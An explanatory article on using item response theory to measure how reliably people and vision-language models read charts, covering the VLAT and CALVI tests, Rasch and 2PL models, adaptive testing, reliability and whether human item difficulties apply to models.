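# Item response theory for measuring how reliably vision-language models read charts

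## What are chart-reading tests and item response theory?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use a table of right and wrong test answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Education researchers use it for large examinations, and medical researchers use it for health questionnaires. Visualization researchers use it to measure how well people read graphs, an ability they call visualization literacy. Researchers now also use IRT to score AI models, including vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

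Two vision-language models can each answer 80% of a set of chart questions correctly while one makes most of its mistakes on maps and the other on stacked bars. Their scores alone don't show whether they read charts equally well. In *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the most widely used chart-reading test, and some scored nearly the same. Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite both scored about 77%, and GPT-5.5 about 80%. On a version with the same chart types but randomized data, GPT-5.5 fell to 66.19%, below both other models.

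*A Principled Way of Assessing Visualization Literacy* (Boy, Rensink and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Rob and Chris, who each answer two of ten graph questions correctly. Rob gets the two easiest right, while Chris gets two fairly hard ones right. Chris may have guessed well, or he may have slipped on easy questions he could normally answer. Judging between these explanations requires measuring the difficulty of each question on the same scale as the ability of the people answering.

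### The Visualization Literacy Assessment Test

Lee and colleagues used the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 multiple-choice items on 12 charts. An item is one scored question with its chart. Nobre, Zhu and colleagues list the charts in *Reading Between the Pixels*: three kinds of bar chart (plain, stacked, and stacked to 100%), two kinds of area chart (plain and stacked), a histogram, a pie chart, a line chart, a bubble chart, a scatterplot, a treemap (nested rectangles sized by value) and a choropleth map (regions shaded by value). Each chart has three to seven items. The items cover eight tasks: retrieving a value, finding an extreme, determining a range, finding a correlation or trend, making comparisons, finding anomalies, finding clusters and identifying a hierarchy.

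One item on the line chart is "What was the price of a barrel of oil in February 2015?" The options are $57.36, $47.82, $50.24 (correct) and $39.72. To answer, a reader finds February on the horizontal axis, goes up to the line, goes across to the vertical axis and picks the option nearest to the value there. The line runs from $37.04 to $60.95 over the year, and the closest wrong option, $47.82, differs from the correct answer by only about a tenth of that range. Nobre and colleagues collected sketches and explanations from people who got VLAT questions wrong, and sorted the mistakes by the stage at which they arise. A reader of the oil chart might look up the wrong month, misunderstand what the axis represents, or find the right point but misread its value, and the answer would be scored zero in each case.

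People have 25 seconds for each VLAT item, so the whole test takes about 22 minutes. In *Testing the Test*, Öney, Abdelaal and colleagues (2024) gave a 12-item short form with the same limit to 13 architects, and only one answered the stacked bar question correctly. They later interviewed seven experts from several fields, who all said the time was too short. A human score on the VLAT therefore reflects speed and composure as well as chart reading, and neither speed nor composure has an obvious counterpart in a model.

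Guessing also raises the scores. Not counting the "Omit" option, 34 of the items have four possible answers, 3 have three and 16 are true-or-false. Someone who picked at random and never omitted would expect 17.5 correct answers, or 33%. The traditional correction for guessing is R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per item. Omitted items are not penalized. Lee and colleagues report a human average on the VLAT of 65.50% before this correction and 51.91% after it. A comparison between people and models can mislead if only one of the scores is corrected.

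A vision-language model receives each test item as an image and a block of text. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, describe the most common design. The system resizes the chart and cuts it into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels. An image encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and an adapter converts these into a form the language model accepts. The language model then processes them and the question text as one sequence and generates an answer. Administering the test means presenting the items to the model and scoring its replies, and researchers have many choices in how to do this. Lee and colleagues told each model to reply with only the letter of the best option, or to choose Omit if unsure. They presented every item in 120 versions, with the options in different orders, and used a second model to extract the chosen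 letter from each reply.

The results go into a response matrix, a table with one row for each respondent (a person or a model) and one column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A person normally answers each item once, but researchers can put the same item to a model as many times as their budget allows. In a pilot study reported in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT each of 53 questions ten times, using a fresh chat each time. To turn such data into a matrix of zeros and ones, researchers must first decide whether a cell represents a single run, the majority result across runs or something else.

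### From ability and difficulty to a probability

IRT places respondents and items on one scale. A respondent's position is its ability, θ, and an item's position is its difficulty, b. The models below all use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The examples here treat θ and b as known, and the next section explains how researchers estimate them from a response matrix.

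The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

A respondent with ability θ = 1 has a probability of σ(0.5), or 62%, of correctly answering an item with difficulty b = 0.5. The model defines an item's difficulty as the ability at which this probability is 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between θ and b, so adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. The zero of the scale is therefore a convention, and Boy and colleagues set it at the ability of an average respondent.

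The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at telling strong respondents from weak ones. The two-parameter model (2PL) drops this restriction and gives each item a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

With a = 2, the same respondent's chance of answering the same item correctly becomes σ(1), or 73%. A weaker respondent at θ = −0.5 would have a 27% chance under the Rasch model and a 12% chance with a = 2. The higher discrimination widens the gap between the two respondents from 35 to 61 percentage points.

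On a multiple-choice test even a hopeless respondent sometimes succeeds. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

For an item with four options, c = 0.25 is a natural starting value, and it gives the respondent at θ = 1 a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or 80%. At θ = b the probability is 62.5% instead of 50%, so the usual definition of difficulty holds only if guessing is ignored. Boy and colleagues found the guessing parameter unhelpful for their graph tests and set it to zero. For models, the right value of c is hard to know in advance because it depends on how often a model picks Omit when the prompt allows it.

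Readers who compare chart papers need to check the sign of b in the 2PL. In *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy*, Cui, Ge and colleagues (2023), who built a shortened VLAT that adapts to the test-taker, write the model with a(θ + b) and call b the item's easiness, which is the difficulty with its sign reversed. For a respondent at θ = 1 and an item with a = 2 and an easiness of 0.5, the probability of a correct answer is 95%, but someone who took the 0.5 for a difficulty would compute 73%.

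Whether the two models at 80% get the same ability estimate depends on the version of IRT. The Rasch model gives them the same estimate if they took the same items, whichever ones they missed, because its estimate of θ then depends only on the number of correct answers. Rob and Chris would also get equal estimates. The difference between them shows up in how well the Rasch model fits their answers. If Rob's two items have difficulty −2 and Chris's two have difficulty 2, Chris's pattern of answers is about 3,000 times less probable than Rob's at any ability, which strongly suggests that luck, carelessness or a second skill affected Chris's answers.

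The 2PL can assign different abilities to respondents with equal scores because it weights items by discrimination, not difficulty. Take ten items, all with b = 0, of which five have a = 2 and five have a = 0.5. Two vision-language models each answer eight correctly. One misses two of the weakly discriminating items, and its answers are most probable at an ability of about 1.8. The other misses two of the sharply discriminating items, and its estimate is about 0.45. The Rasch model would place both at 1.39. When everyone takes the same test, neither the Rasch model nor the 2PL gives more credit for hard questions. Difficulty affects the comparison when respondents take different sets of items, since a score of 80% on hard items implies more ability than 80% on easy ones.

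How precisely a test measures a respondent also depends on the difficulty of its items. Cui and colleagues use item information, the standard measure for the 2PL. It equals a²P(1 − P) and is highest when the respondent has a 50% chance of success. The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the summed information. If all 53 VLAT items had a = 1 and the same difficulty, a model with an 80% chance of success on each would have a standard error of 0.34. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 99.73% in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Under the same assumptions, its standard error at that level would be 2.6, far too large to rank it against any other model with a near-perfect score.

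### Four assumptions

These estimates mean little unless the answers fit the assumptions of the item response models. Four assumptions matter for scoring vision-language models, and researchers can check each against data.

Unidimensionality is the assumption that one ability accounts for the systematic differences between respondents. If reading maps and reading stacked bars were separate skills in models, a single θ would average over them, and the two models at 80% could not be compared on a common scale. Boy and colleagues had a similar problem when testing people. When the items in their pilot tests varied in too many ways at once, IRT models did not fit the answers, and they suspected that additional abilities were involved.

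Local independence means that a respondent's answers to different items are unrelated once ability is fixed. *Local Independence*, a page of technical documentation for the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), defines the probability of a whole pattern of answers, given the individual's ability, as the product of the probabilities of the single answers. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of two items correctly, it should get both right 64% of the time. If both items depend on reading the same axis, the model may tend to get both right or both wrong, and the figure could be as high as 80%. The VLAT risks violating local independence because its 53 items share 12 charts.

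Respondent independence is the matching assumption that different test-takers' answers to an item are unrelated once their abilities are fixed. Two strong models can agree on most items without violating it, simply because both are usually right. The assumption fails when respondents agree more than their abilities explain, as when two pupils copy from each other. If two models each have a 20% chance of failing an item, both will fail it 4% of the time if they are independent, but 20% of the time if their errors always coincide.

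Finally, item parameters have to stay the same across groups. An item that is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability shows differential item functioning (DIF). In one VLAT item, test takers use a map to judge whether unemployment was higher in Washington than in Wisconsin. Most of the architects Öney and colleagues observed understood the question and the map but spent most of their time looking for the two states. People who know American geography would probably find the item easier, even if they read maps no better. When researchers apply item difficulties estimated from people's answers to models, they assume there is no DIF between these two very different groups.

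Local independence and respondent independence are easy to confuse because both concern answers that are more alike than they should be. A small invented response matrix shows the difference. In this matrix, all four models score 80%. Items 1 and 2 use the same line chart, and every other item has its own chart.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
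| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Model A fails both items on the line chart. If a single misreading of the axis caused both failures, columns 1 and 2 are connected, and local independence is in doubt. Models B and C fail the same two items, which have nothing in common on the page. If they fail because both learned from the same faulty examples, rows B and C are connected, and respondent independence is in doubt. In a table this small, either pattern could be chance. Two failures placed at random among ten items would fall on a particular pair one time in 45. Researchers need many more items to establish a link between rows, and many more respondents to establish one between columns.

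Shared training data primarily threatens independence between the rows (models). Models B and C could each satisfy local independence perfectly, with every answer unrelated to that model's other answers, and still make the same mistakes as each other. A check that looks only for linked items is not suited to detecting this. Training data can also create dependence between the columns (items). If some of the models saw the VLAT's bubble chart of metro systems during training and others did not, scores on its seven items will tend to be correlated across models. Some authors use "local dependence" for both problems. A review by Itamiya (2025) lists shared factors within clusters among the causes of local dependence and covers models that handle dependencies between persons and between items simultaneously.

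The two failures also affect different estimates. Linked items count the same evidence about a model twice, so its ability looks more precisely measured than it is. Linked respondents make the item estimates look too precise in the same way. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one base model fill twenty rows of the matrix, but they may provide little more information about an item's difficulty than two or three unrelated models would.

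## How were graph-reading tests calibrated on people?

To calibrate a test, researchers give its items to a sample of people and estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from their answers. Boy and colleagues calibrated four short tests: two on line graphs, one on bar charts and one on scatterplots. For each test, they recruited 40 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded people who clicked through too fast to have read the questions, and one person whose data was spoiled by a technical fault. This left 34 to 39 people per test.

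To avoid the misfit seen in their pilot tests, the researchers kept the designs narrow. Each test had twelve items, two for each of six tasks, such as finding the maximum or estimating an average. In the first line-graph test, the two versions of a task differed only in whether the graph contained data irrelevant to the question. The researchers also presented national unemployment figures as figures for planets in the year 2813, so that nobody could answer from knowledge of the countries.

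Each person answered every item five times, with 11 seconds per attempt, and earned a 1 in the response matrix if at least three attempts were right. When the researchers rescored the bar chart test using a single attempt per item, the Rasch model no longer fit. Repetition also makes it safer to set the guessing parameter to zero, as they did. Someone who guessed independently among four options each time would get 25% of single attempts right, but at least three out of five right only about 10% of the time.

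### From answers to item parameters

Boy and colleagues first fitted the Rasch model, then checked whether the 2PL fit the answers significantly better. It did for the first line-graph test and the scatterplot test, while the Rasch model was good enough for the other two. They then removed items with a discrimination below 0.8, which did little to separate strong readers from weak ones, and items that duplicated others. The final tests had eight to ten items each. All four measured people of below-average ability best, because most of the items were easy.

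Some of the estimates show that 34 people are too few to measure every item well. Three line-graph items received discriminations above 51. At that value, a person whose ability is 0.1 below the item's difficulty would have less than a 1% chance of success, and a person 0.1 above it more than 99%. A real question is unlikely to separate people that sharply. More plausibly, the few people who failed these items happened to be the lowest scorers in a small sample. On the bar chart test, everyone got four items right, and the software gave those items a difficulty of −25.6, which means only that they were too easy for this sample to measure.

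The choice of items also affected the ability scale. After the researchers removed six easy bar chart items, only 14.3% of the participants had an ability above zero, which was supposed to be the average. When they restored two of the six and used the same answers, the share rose to 42.8%.

The researchers cited the fit of the models and six items shared by the two line-graph tests as evidence that the tests measured a single ability. The shared items kept nearly the same order of difficulty in both groups of people, and one model fit the combined data acceptably. This is reasonable but not strong support for an ability to read simple line graphs, because a test of fit on 34 people can miss sizeable departures from the model. The bar chart and scatterplot tests shared no items with the others, so the researchers could not place them on the same scale. They wrote that a general test of visualization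 literacy would need to vary the type of chart within one test.

The VLAT varies the type of chart, and its developers first analysed it with classical test theory, which predates IRT. The classical difficulty index is the share of people who answer an item correctly, so a high value means an easy item. The discrimination index measures how much better high scorers do on the item than low scorers. Both indices depend on who takes the test. Under the Rasch model, an item with difficulty b = 0 would have a classical difficulty index of 0.50 in a group of people with ability θ = 0 and 0.73 in a group with θ = 1, although b is the same for both groups.

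Cui and colleagues obtained the original answers of 191 people from the VLAT's developers and fitted a Bayesian 2PL to them. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a distribution over the values that seem plausible before looking at the data, and updates it with the answers. For the VLAT, the model estimates 191 abilities, 53 difficulties and 53 discriminations together from about 10,000 answers. The prior keeps these estimates from becoming extreme, so an item that everybody answers correctly gets a low difficulty rather than an implausible value such as −25.6.

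This model has no guessing parameter, which is harder to defend here than in the tests with five attempts. Anyone who guessed on the VLAT's true-or-false items instead of choosing Omit would be right about half the time. In the fitted curves, these lucky answers usually make the items look easier and less discriminating than they are.

A larger sample makes the difficulty estimates more precise. Under the Rasch model, if the abilities are known and half of the people answer an item correctly, the standard error of its difficulty is 2/√N for N people, which is 0.34 for 34 people and 0.14 for 191. Falessi, Golia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these calibrations in *Beyond Literacy*, giving 1,083 people 32 items on eight charts, for a standard error of about 0.06. The items' Rasch difficulties ranged from −2.38 to 2.36. They then used 22 facts about the person and the item to predict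 whether the person would answer the item correctly. The item's Rasch difficulty alone predicted this almost as well as all 22 together, and facts such as age, profession and experience with charts added little.

Researchers calibrated a test on misleading charts, the Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations (CALVI), in the same way. Its bank has 45 trick items, each built on one of 11 ways a chart can mislead, such as a vertical axis whose numbers do not match the spacing of its tick marks. A test-taker sees 15 trick items mixed with 15 ordinary ones, and only the trick items count towards the ability estimate. The researchers used a Bayesian 2PL from the start, fitted to answers from 497 people.

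The Mini-VLAT, the short form of the VLAT that the architects took, was developed more simply. According to Öney and colleagues, its makers kept one item for each of the 12 chart types and chose it by how well it correlated with the total score. This favours items that agree with the rest of the test. With only one item per chart type, a person's result on maps, for example, is a single right or wrong answer.

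### From three answers to an ability

Once researchers know the item parameters, they can score a new person without refitting the model. Suppose a person answers three items with discriminations and difficulties (a, b) of (1.0, −1), (1.5, 0) and (0.8, 1.5), getting the first two right and the third wrong.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example limits ability to five values, from −2 to 2. The prior is a standard normal distribution, which makes values near zero most plausible. For each possible ability, the 2PL gives the probability of each of the three answers. Because of local independence, the probability of the whole pattern is the product of these three probabilities. Multiplying that product by the prior and rescaling the five results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, which is the probability of each ability given the answers.

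| θ | Prior | Item 1 right | Item 2 right | Item 3 wrong | Product of the three | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| −1 | 0.244 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| 0 | 0.403 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.281 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.431 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.364 | 0.077 |

The ability estimate is the posterior mean, which is the sum of each θ times its posterior probability. Here it is about 0.48, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.76. After three answers, the person could easily be somewhat below average or well above it.

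The prior has a large influence when there are few answers. The answers alone are most probable at an ability of about 1.1, and the prior lowers the estimate to 0.48. The prior also makes it possible to estimate ability from a perfect score. If the person had answered all three items correctly, those answers would become more probable as ability increased, so without a prior there would be no finite estimate.

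### Choosing the next question

The next item should be the one that narrows the estimate most. At θ = 0.48, the three items have item information a²P(1 − P) of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.14. Their sum, 0.78, is the test information, which gives a standard error of 1/√0.78, or 1.13. The posterior standard deviation of 0.76 is smaller because it also uses the prior, which adds the equivalent of one unit of information.

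Now suppose that three items remain in the bank:

| Remaining item | a | b | Information at θ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.17 |

Item C is the most discriminating of the three, but it is so hard that the person would almost certainly fail it, and their answer would therefore add little information. An adaptive test would choose item A. A right answer would raise the estimate from 0.48 to 0.83, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.14. The test then recalculates the information of the remaining items at the new estimate and chooses the next one.

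Cui and colleagues built adaptive versions of both the VLAT and CALVI on this principle. Each test starts by assuming that the test taker has the average ability of the original sample. Choosing items only by how informative they are could leave out whole chart types, so the researchers required the adaptive VLAT to cover all 12 chart types and all eight tasks. The program keeps a list of what it has not yet covered. It picks the most informative item overall until the number of questions left equals the length of the list. After that, each item has to cover something on the list.

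Researchers chose the length of the adaptive VLAT by simulating 500 people and comparing standard errors for tests of 19 to 53 items. They settled on 27 items, about half of the original. When 86 real people took both versions, the adaptive test's standard error was on average only 8.9% larger than the full test's. If all 53 items were equally informative, dropping 26 of them would have raised it by about 40%. Much of the full VLAT therefore adds little to the measurement of any particular person.

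The adaptive CALVI chooses 11 trick items from the whole bank of 45, while the original test uses a fixed 15. Among 90 people, the adaptive test's standard error was only 2.3% larger. The researchers kept four ordinary items so that a test-taker can't do well simply by choosing "Cannot be inferred/inadequate information" every time. That option is very often the right answer when it appears in the trick items, so the four ordinary items include it as a wrong answer.

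### How reproducible are the scores?

Cui and colleagues gave each adaptive test to the same people twice, a week apart. They measured agreement between the two sittings with the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the variance within each person. It equals 1 if nobody's score changes. It was 0.98 for both the adaptive VLAT (47 people, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.00) and the adaptive CALVI (73 people, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.00). A second analysis of the same CALVI data gave 0.77, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.85.

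The two CALVI figures differ because the analyses treat measurement error differently. A short test estimates ability imprecisely, so a person's two scores will differ even if their ability has not changed. The analysis that produced 0.98 uses each score's standard error to separate this noise from real change, and counts only real change as variance within a person. The analysis that produced 0.77 does not adjust for the noise, so it counts that as variance within a person too.

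Suppose, for illustration, that the variance between people is 1, real change over a week has a variance of 0.02, and measurement error has a variance of 0.28. The correlation is 1/1.02, or 0.98, without the error and 1/1.30, or 0.77, with it. An error of that size is realistic. A later study, *Read, Critique, or Sketch?* (Cutler, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), reported an average posterior standard deviation of about 0.55 (a variance of about 0.30) for ability estimates from CALVI's 15 trick items.

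Cui and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.98 as their main result, arguing that ignoring measurement error underestimates reliability. That figure is appropriate for judging whether the ability is stable over a week. The 0.77 figure, which does not model measurement error, is a better guide to how far to trust a single person's score, because a single score includes that error. For the adaptive VLAT, they published only the figure that models the error.

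The adaptive VLAT's correlation with the full VLAT was 0.81 among 86 people (interval 0.72 to 0.87). The equivalent figure for CALVI was 0.66. The researchers call 0.81 high because a common guideline recommends at least 0.70. But it also comes from a model that allows for measurement error, and every item in the adaptive test comes from the full one. If both versions measured the same ability, and that ability hardly changes in a week, the correlation should also be close to 0.98. One possible explanation for the gap is that people who took the adaptive test twice saw many of the same questions both times. Any quirks in how they read particular charts would then repeat and look like stable ability. The full test has 26 other items, which would dilute this effect.

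### Is graph reading one ability in people?

Cui and colleagues also estimated how strongly performance on one chart type correlates with performance on another. The correlation was 0.83 between scatterplots and bubble charts, 0.82 between the two kinds of stacked bar chart, and 0.81 between scatterplots and line charts. Choropleth maps had no correlation above 0.38 with any other chart type, and the highest for stacked area charts was 0.52. Tasks were more closely related than chart types, with a correlation of 0.93 between retrieving a value and making comparisons. A single θ therefore summarizes most of the VLAT fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how well a person reads maps. Knowledge of geography may be part of the reason, as with the architects. In the CALVI, most pairs of misleading techniques had only weak or moderate correlations, and those for overplotting (so many data points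 that they hide one another) ranged from −0.21 to 0.34.

In a larger study, *Evaluating convergence between two data visualization literacy assessments*, Brockbank, Verma and colleagues (2025) gave the VLAT and a 13-item graph test from health research to 1,113 American adults, without a time limit. People who did well on one test generally did well on the other, and people who had taken more mathematics courses did better overall. To find the skills behind the scores, the researchers tried to predict each person's errors from the chart type, from the question type, and from a small number of factors that an algorithm extracted from the answers. The extracted factors predicted errors much better than either of the test designers' categories.

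This counts against the idea that each chart type or each task is a separate skill. It also suggests that graph reading involves more than one ability, but that conclusion is less certain because Brockbank and colleagues used a linear factor model. When answers are scored right or wrong, such models can produce extra factors simply because some items are much easier than others. An item response model with several abilities would be a better check.

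Ability should also stay constant while a person takes the test. In the survey by Falessi and colleagues, each person answered four questions about each of eight charts. People were significantly worse at naming the chart type on the eighth chart than on the first, but their success at extracting a piece of information stayed almost constant. The researchers suspect fatigue, which affects recalling technical terms more than reading values.

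Two studies from 2026 examined whether chart-reading tests measure more than the ability to answer set questions. Cutler and colleagues tested 42 online workers, 21 students who had taken a visualization course and 17 visualization researchers. Each person took the Mini-VLAT and the trick items of CALVI, sketched charts for five datasets, and critiqued three published or adapted charts aloud. The team scored all four tests with 2PL models. The abilities estimated from CALVI, sketching and critique correlated with one another at 0.52 to 0.59, but with ability on the Mini-VLAT at only 0.30 to 0.39.

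Most participants scored above 80% on the Mini-VLAT, and the researchers' scores did not differ significantly from the online workers'. A test that is too easy measures good readers imprecisely, which lowers its correlations with other measures. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole gap. The average posterior standard deviation was 0.65 to 0.70 for the Mini-VLAT and about 0.55 for CALVI. If abilities have a standard deviation of 1, that difference would reduce the Mini-VLAT's correlations by only about a tenth compared with CALVI's. The other correlations may also be somewhat too high, because one person graded both the sketches and the critiques and recognized many of the researchers' voices. With 80 participants, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

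The other study, *Do Visualization Literacy Assessment Tests Account for High-Level Visualization Comprehension?* (Ambati, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), examined what people take from a chart when nobody asks them a specific question. Each of the 80 participants described in their own words what they understood from 16 charts, drawn from a set of 40 that came mostly from news outlets and public data sources. Two of the researchers rated how closely each description matched the designer's intended message, from no match to a complete match. The participants also took the Mini-VLAT, which correlates at 0.75 with the full VLAT, according to earlier work that the researchers cite.

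Mini-VLAT scores did not predict the ratings (p = 0.58). The lowest scorers produced complete matches more often than the highest scorers (32.9% vs. 24.1%). Yet people differed consistently in how well their descriptions matched, and these differences accounted for more of the variation than differences between charts. Some stable trait that the Mini-VLAT did not measure therefore affected the ratings. It may be comprehension, but it may also be willingness to write a detailed answer, since a complete match had to mention specific statistics and patterns.

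Ambati and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Mini-VLAT scores as a stand-in for this kind of understanding. Their data support that advice but do not rule out a relationship between the two. The reported estimate and p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.24 to 0.13 for the effect of each additional point on the Mini-VLAT. At the upper end of that interval, moving from the lowest score in the sample (3) to the highest (11) would nearly triple the odds of a better rating.

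## Can difficulties measured on people be used to score models?

A researcher could score a vision-language model using the item parameters that Cui and colleagues estimated for the VLAT. The researcher would give the model the 53 items, treat its answers like those of a new person, and compute its ability as in the three-item example above. An ability of 1 would place the model about one standard deviation above the average of the 191 people whose answers produced the parameters. This method would take little work because no other model would have to take the test.

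Difficulties measured on people can be used to score models only if the items keep their relative difficulty when models take them. If an item is hard for people but easy for models, the human parameters underestimate how often a model of a given ability will answer it correctly, so the model's ability estimate comes out too high. An item that is easy for people but hard for models makes the estimate too low.

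### Model scores on the VLAT and CALVI

In *Benchmarking Visual Language Models on Standardized Visualization Literacy Tests*, Pandey and Ottley (2025) gave both tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision. Each model took each test ten times, with the questions and answer options in random order. Claude scored 67.9% on the VLAT, slightly above the human average of 65.5%, and the other three scored between 42.5% and 49.8%.

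All four models did badly on misleading charts, scoring between 21.8% and 30.0% on CALVI's 45 trick items, while people averaged 39%. Claude had the best score of the four on the VLAT, 0.2 human standard deviations above the average person, and the worst on CALVI, 1.1 below. This alone does not rule out using difficulties measured on people to score models. A person could have the same profile, since the short form of the VLAT correlates only weakly with CALVI in people.

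The results for particular kinds of trick are stronger evidence against using human difficulties to score models. When a chart showed raw totals that needed adjusting, for example for population, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini always answered correctly, but only about 10% of people did. When a scale ran in an unusual direction, about half of the people answered correctly, but only 8 to 18% of the models' answers were right. So the trick that was harder for people was easier for the models. CALVI has only about four items per kind of trick, so other items of the same kind might give different percentages. But this scoring method uses the human difficulty of each item, and for some of these items that difficulty is badly wrong for models.

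By 2026, the strongest models were close to the maximum VLAT score. Eight of the 15 models that Lee and colleagues tested beat the human average. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 52.9 of the 53 items, and Claude-Opus-4.7 scored about 50.3 (94.87%). Grok-4.3 scored 44.36% and Grok-4.20 scored 37.89%, although both rose above 74% when the prompt asked for an explanation. The VLAT still separates weak models from strong ones, but the best two differ by fewer than three items.

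Near-perfect scores also fall outside the range of the human data, in which the highest score among the 191 people was 50 right answers. No one in that sample performed at the level of the best models, so an ability estimate at that level depends heavily on the assumed shape of the 2PL curve and on the prior.

To make prior knowledge less useful, Seto and colleagues wrote new questions and charts modeled on the VLAT and ran each item 120 times. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.68%, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.12% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.94%. Claude's true score was probably higher, because it often gave long explanations that the scoring program marked wrong even when they reached the correct answer. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 41 of the 53 items correctly every time, so even with new charts, those 41 items cannot separate it from a better model.

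### Do people and models fail the same items?

A model can match the average human score while failing entirely different items from the ones people fail. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) compared people and models item by item. Their collection, CHART-6, combines six tests with a total of 851 items. Besides the VLAT and CALVI, it contains GGR, the graph test from health research that Brockbank and colleagues paired with the VLAT; HOLF and HOLF-Multi, two sets of questions on computer-generated charts; and 125 items from ChartQA, an AI benchmark that uses charts from the web.

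The eight models in the study are now old. GPT-4V was the strongest, and the others were open models, including two with only 0.3 billion parameters. Verma and colleagues write that newer systems such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 solve many complex chart tasks. The accuracies in CHART-6 are therefore out of date, but its methods are still useful.

Each model answered every item ten times, and many replies were invalid. A multiple-choice reply counted as valid only if it matched one of the options after processing, and a numerical reply had to contain a single number. The share of valid replies ranged from 32% for LLaVA1.6-Yi-34B to 83% for MatCha. The researchers analysed the data twice, once with only valid replies and once with invalid replies marked wrong. On the ChartQA items, GPT-4V was 6 percentage points behind people in the first analysis, a gap that could be due to chance, and 26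 points behind in the second.

Anyone who builds a response matrix must either score an unusable reply as zero or leave its cell empty. IRT can estimate ability with some cells empty, but the estimate will be too high if a model tends to give unusable replies to the items it cannot solve. If every unusable reply is scored as zero, the estimate reflects the ability to follow a format as well as the ability to read charts.

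To compare error patterns, the researchers calculated the share of right answers on each item, once for people and once for each model, and correlated the two lists. They also split the human participants randomly into halves and correlated the halves with each other. After a correction for the smaller size of each half, this gives the human noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a model could be expected to reach given the sampling error in the human data. With invalid replies marked wrong, GPT-4V was the closest model to people on every test:

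| Test | Items | GPT-4V's correlation with people | Human noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 13 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 53 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CALVI | 60 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| HOLF | 384 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi | 216 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ChartQA items | 125 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that every model's errors differed reliably from the human pattern. That is correct when the pattern is the average of many people, but scoring models with human difficulties only requires a model to behave like one more person, and one person does not reach the noise ceiling either. On the VLAT, human success rates vary across items with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so an average person's item scores (0 or 1) would correlate with the group's success rates at about 0.26/√(0.655 × 0.345), or 0.55. GPT-4V's correlation on the VLAT was 0.38, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.57, which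 just includes 0.55. Its answers were probably less typical than an average person's, but the gap is much smaller than a ceiling of 1.00 suggests.

The results by chart type also suggest that difficulty differs between people and GPT-4V. GPT-4V did worse than people on most types, especially stacked bar charts and icon arrays (grids of small symbols, often used to show health risks). It did better than people on multiple-choice questions about stacked area and bubble charts.

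Newer models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors don't follow the human order of difficulty. Seto and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 Pro had a success rate below 90% on eight items. These items were slightly easier than the rest for people, who had averaged 71% on the corresponding items of the original VLAT and about 65% on the other 45. On stacked area charts, 97% of people found an extreme value correctly, but GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, and Gemini 3 Flash did in only 35% of trials. All three models always compared absolute values correctly on this type of chart, which only 20% of people managed.

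These comparisons have a weakness, because the models answered questions about new charts and the people had answered questions about the originals. A new chart may be harder to read than the original, and a mistake in the answer key would also produce a success rate of zero. Such a mistake is less likely where the models disagree, as they did on one map comparison that GPT-5.2 Pro got right in 1% of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 in 96% and Gemini 3 Flash in 100%.

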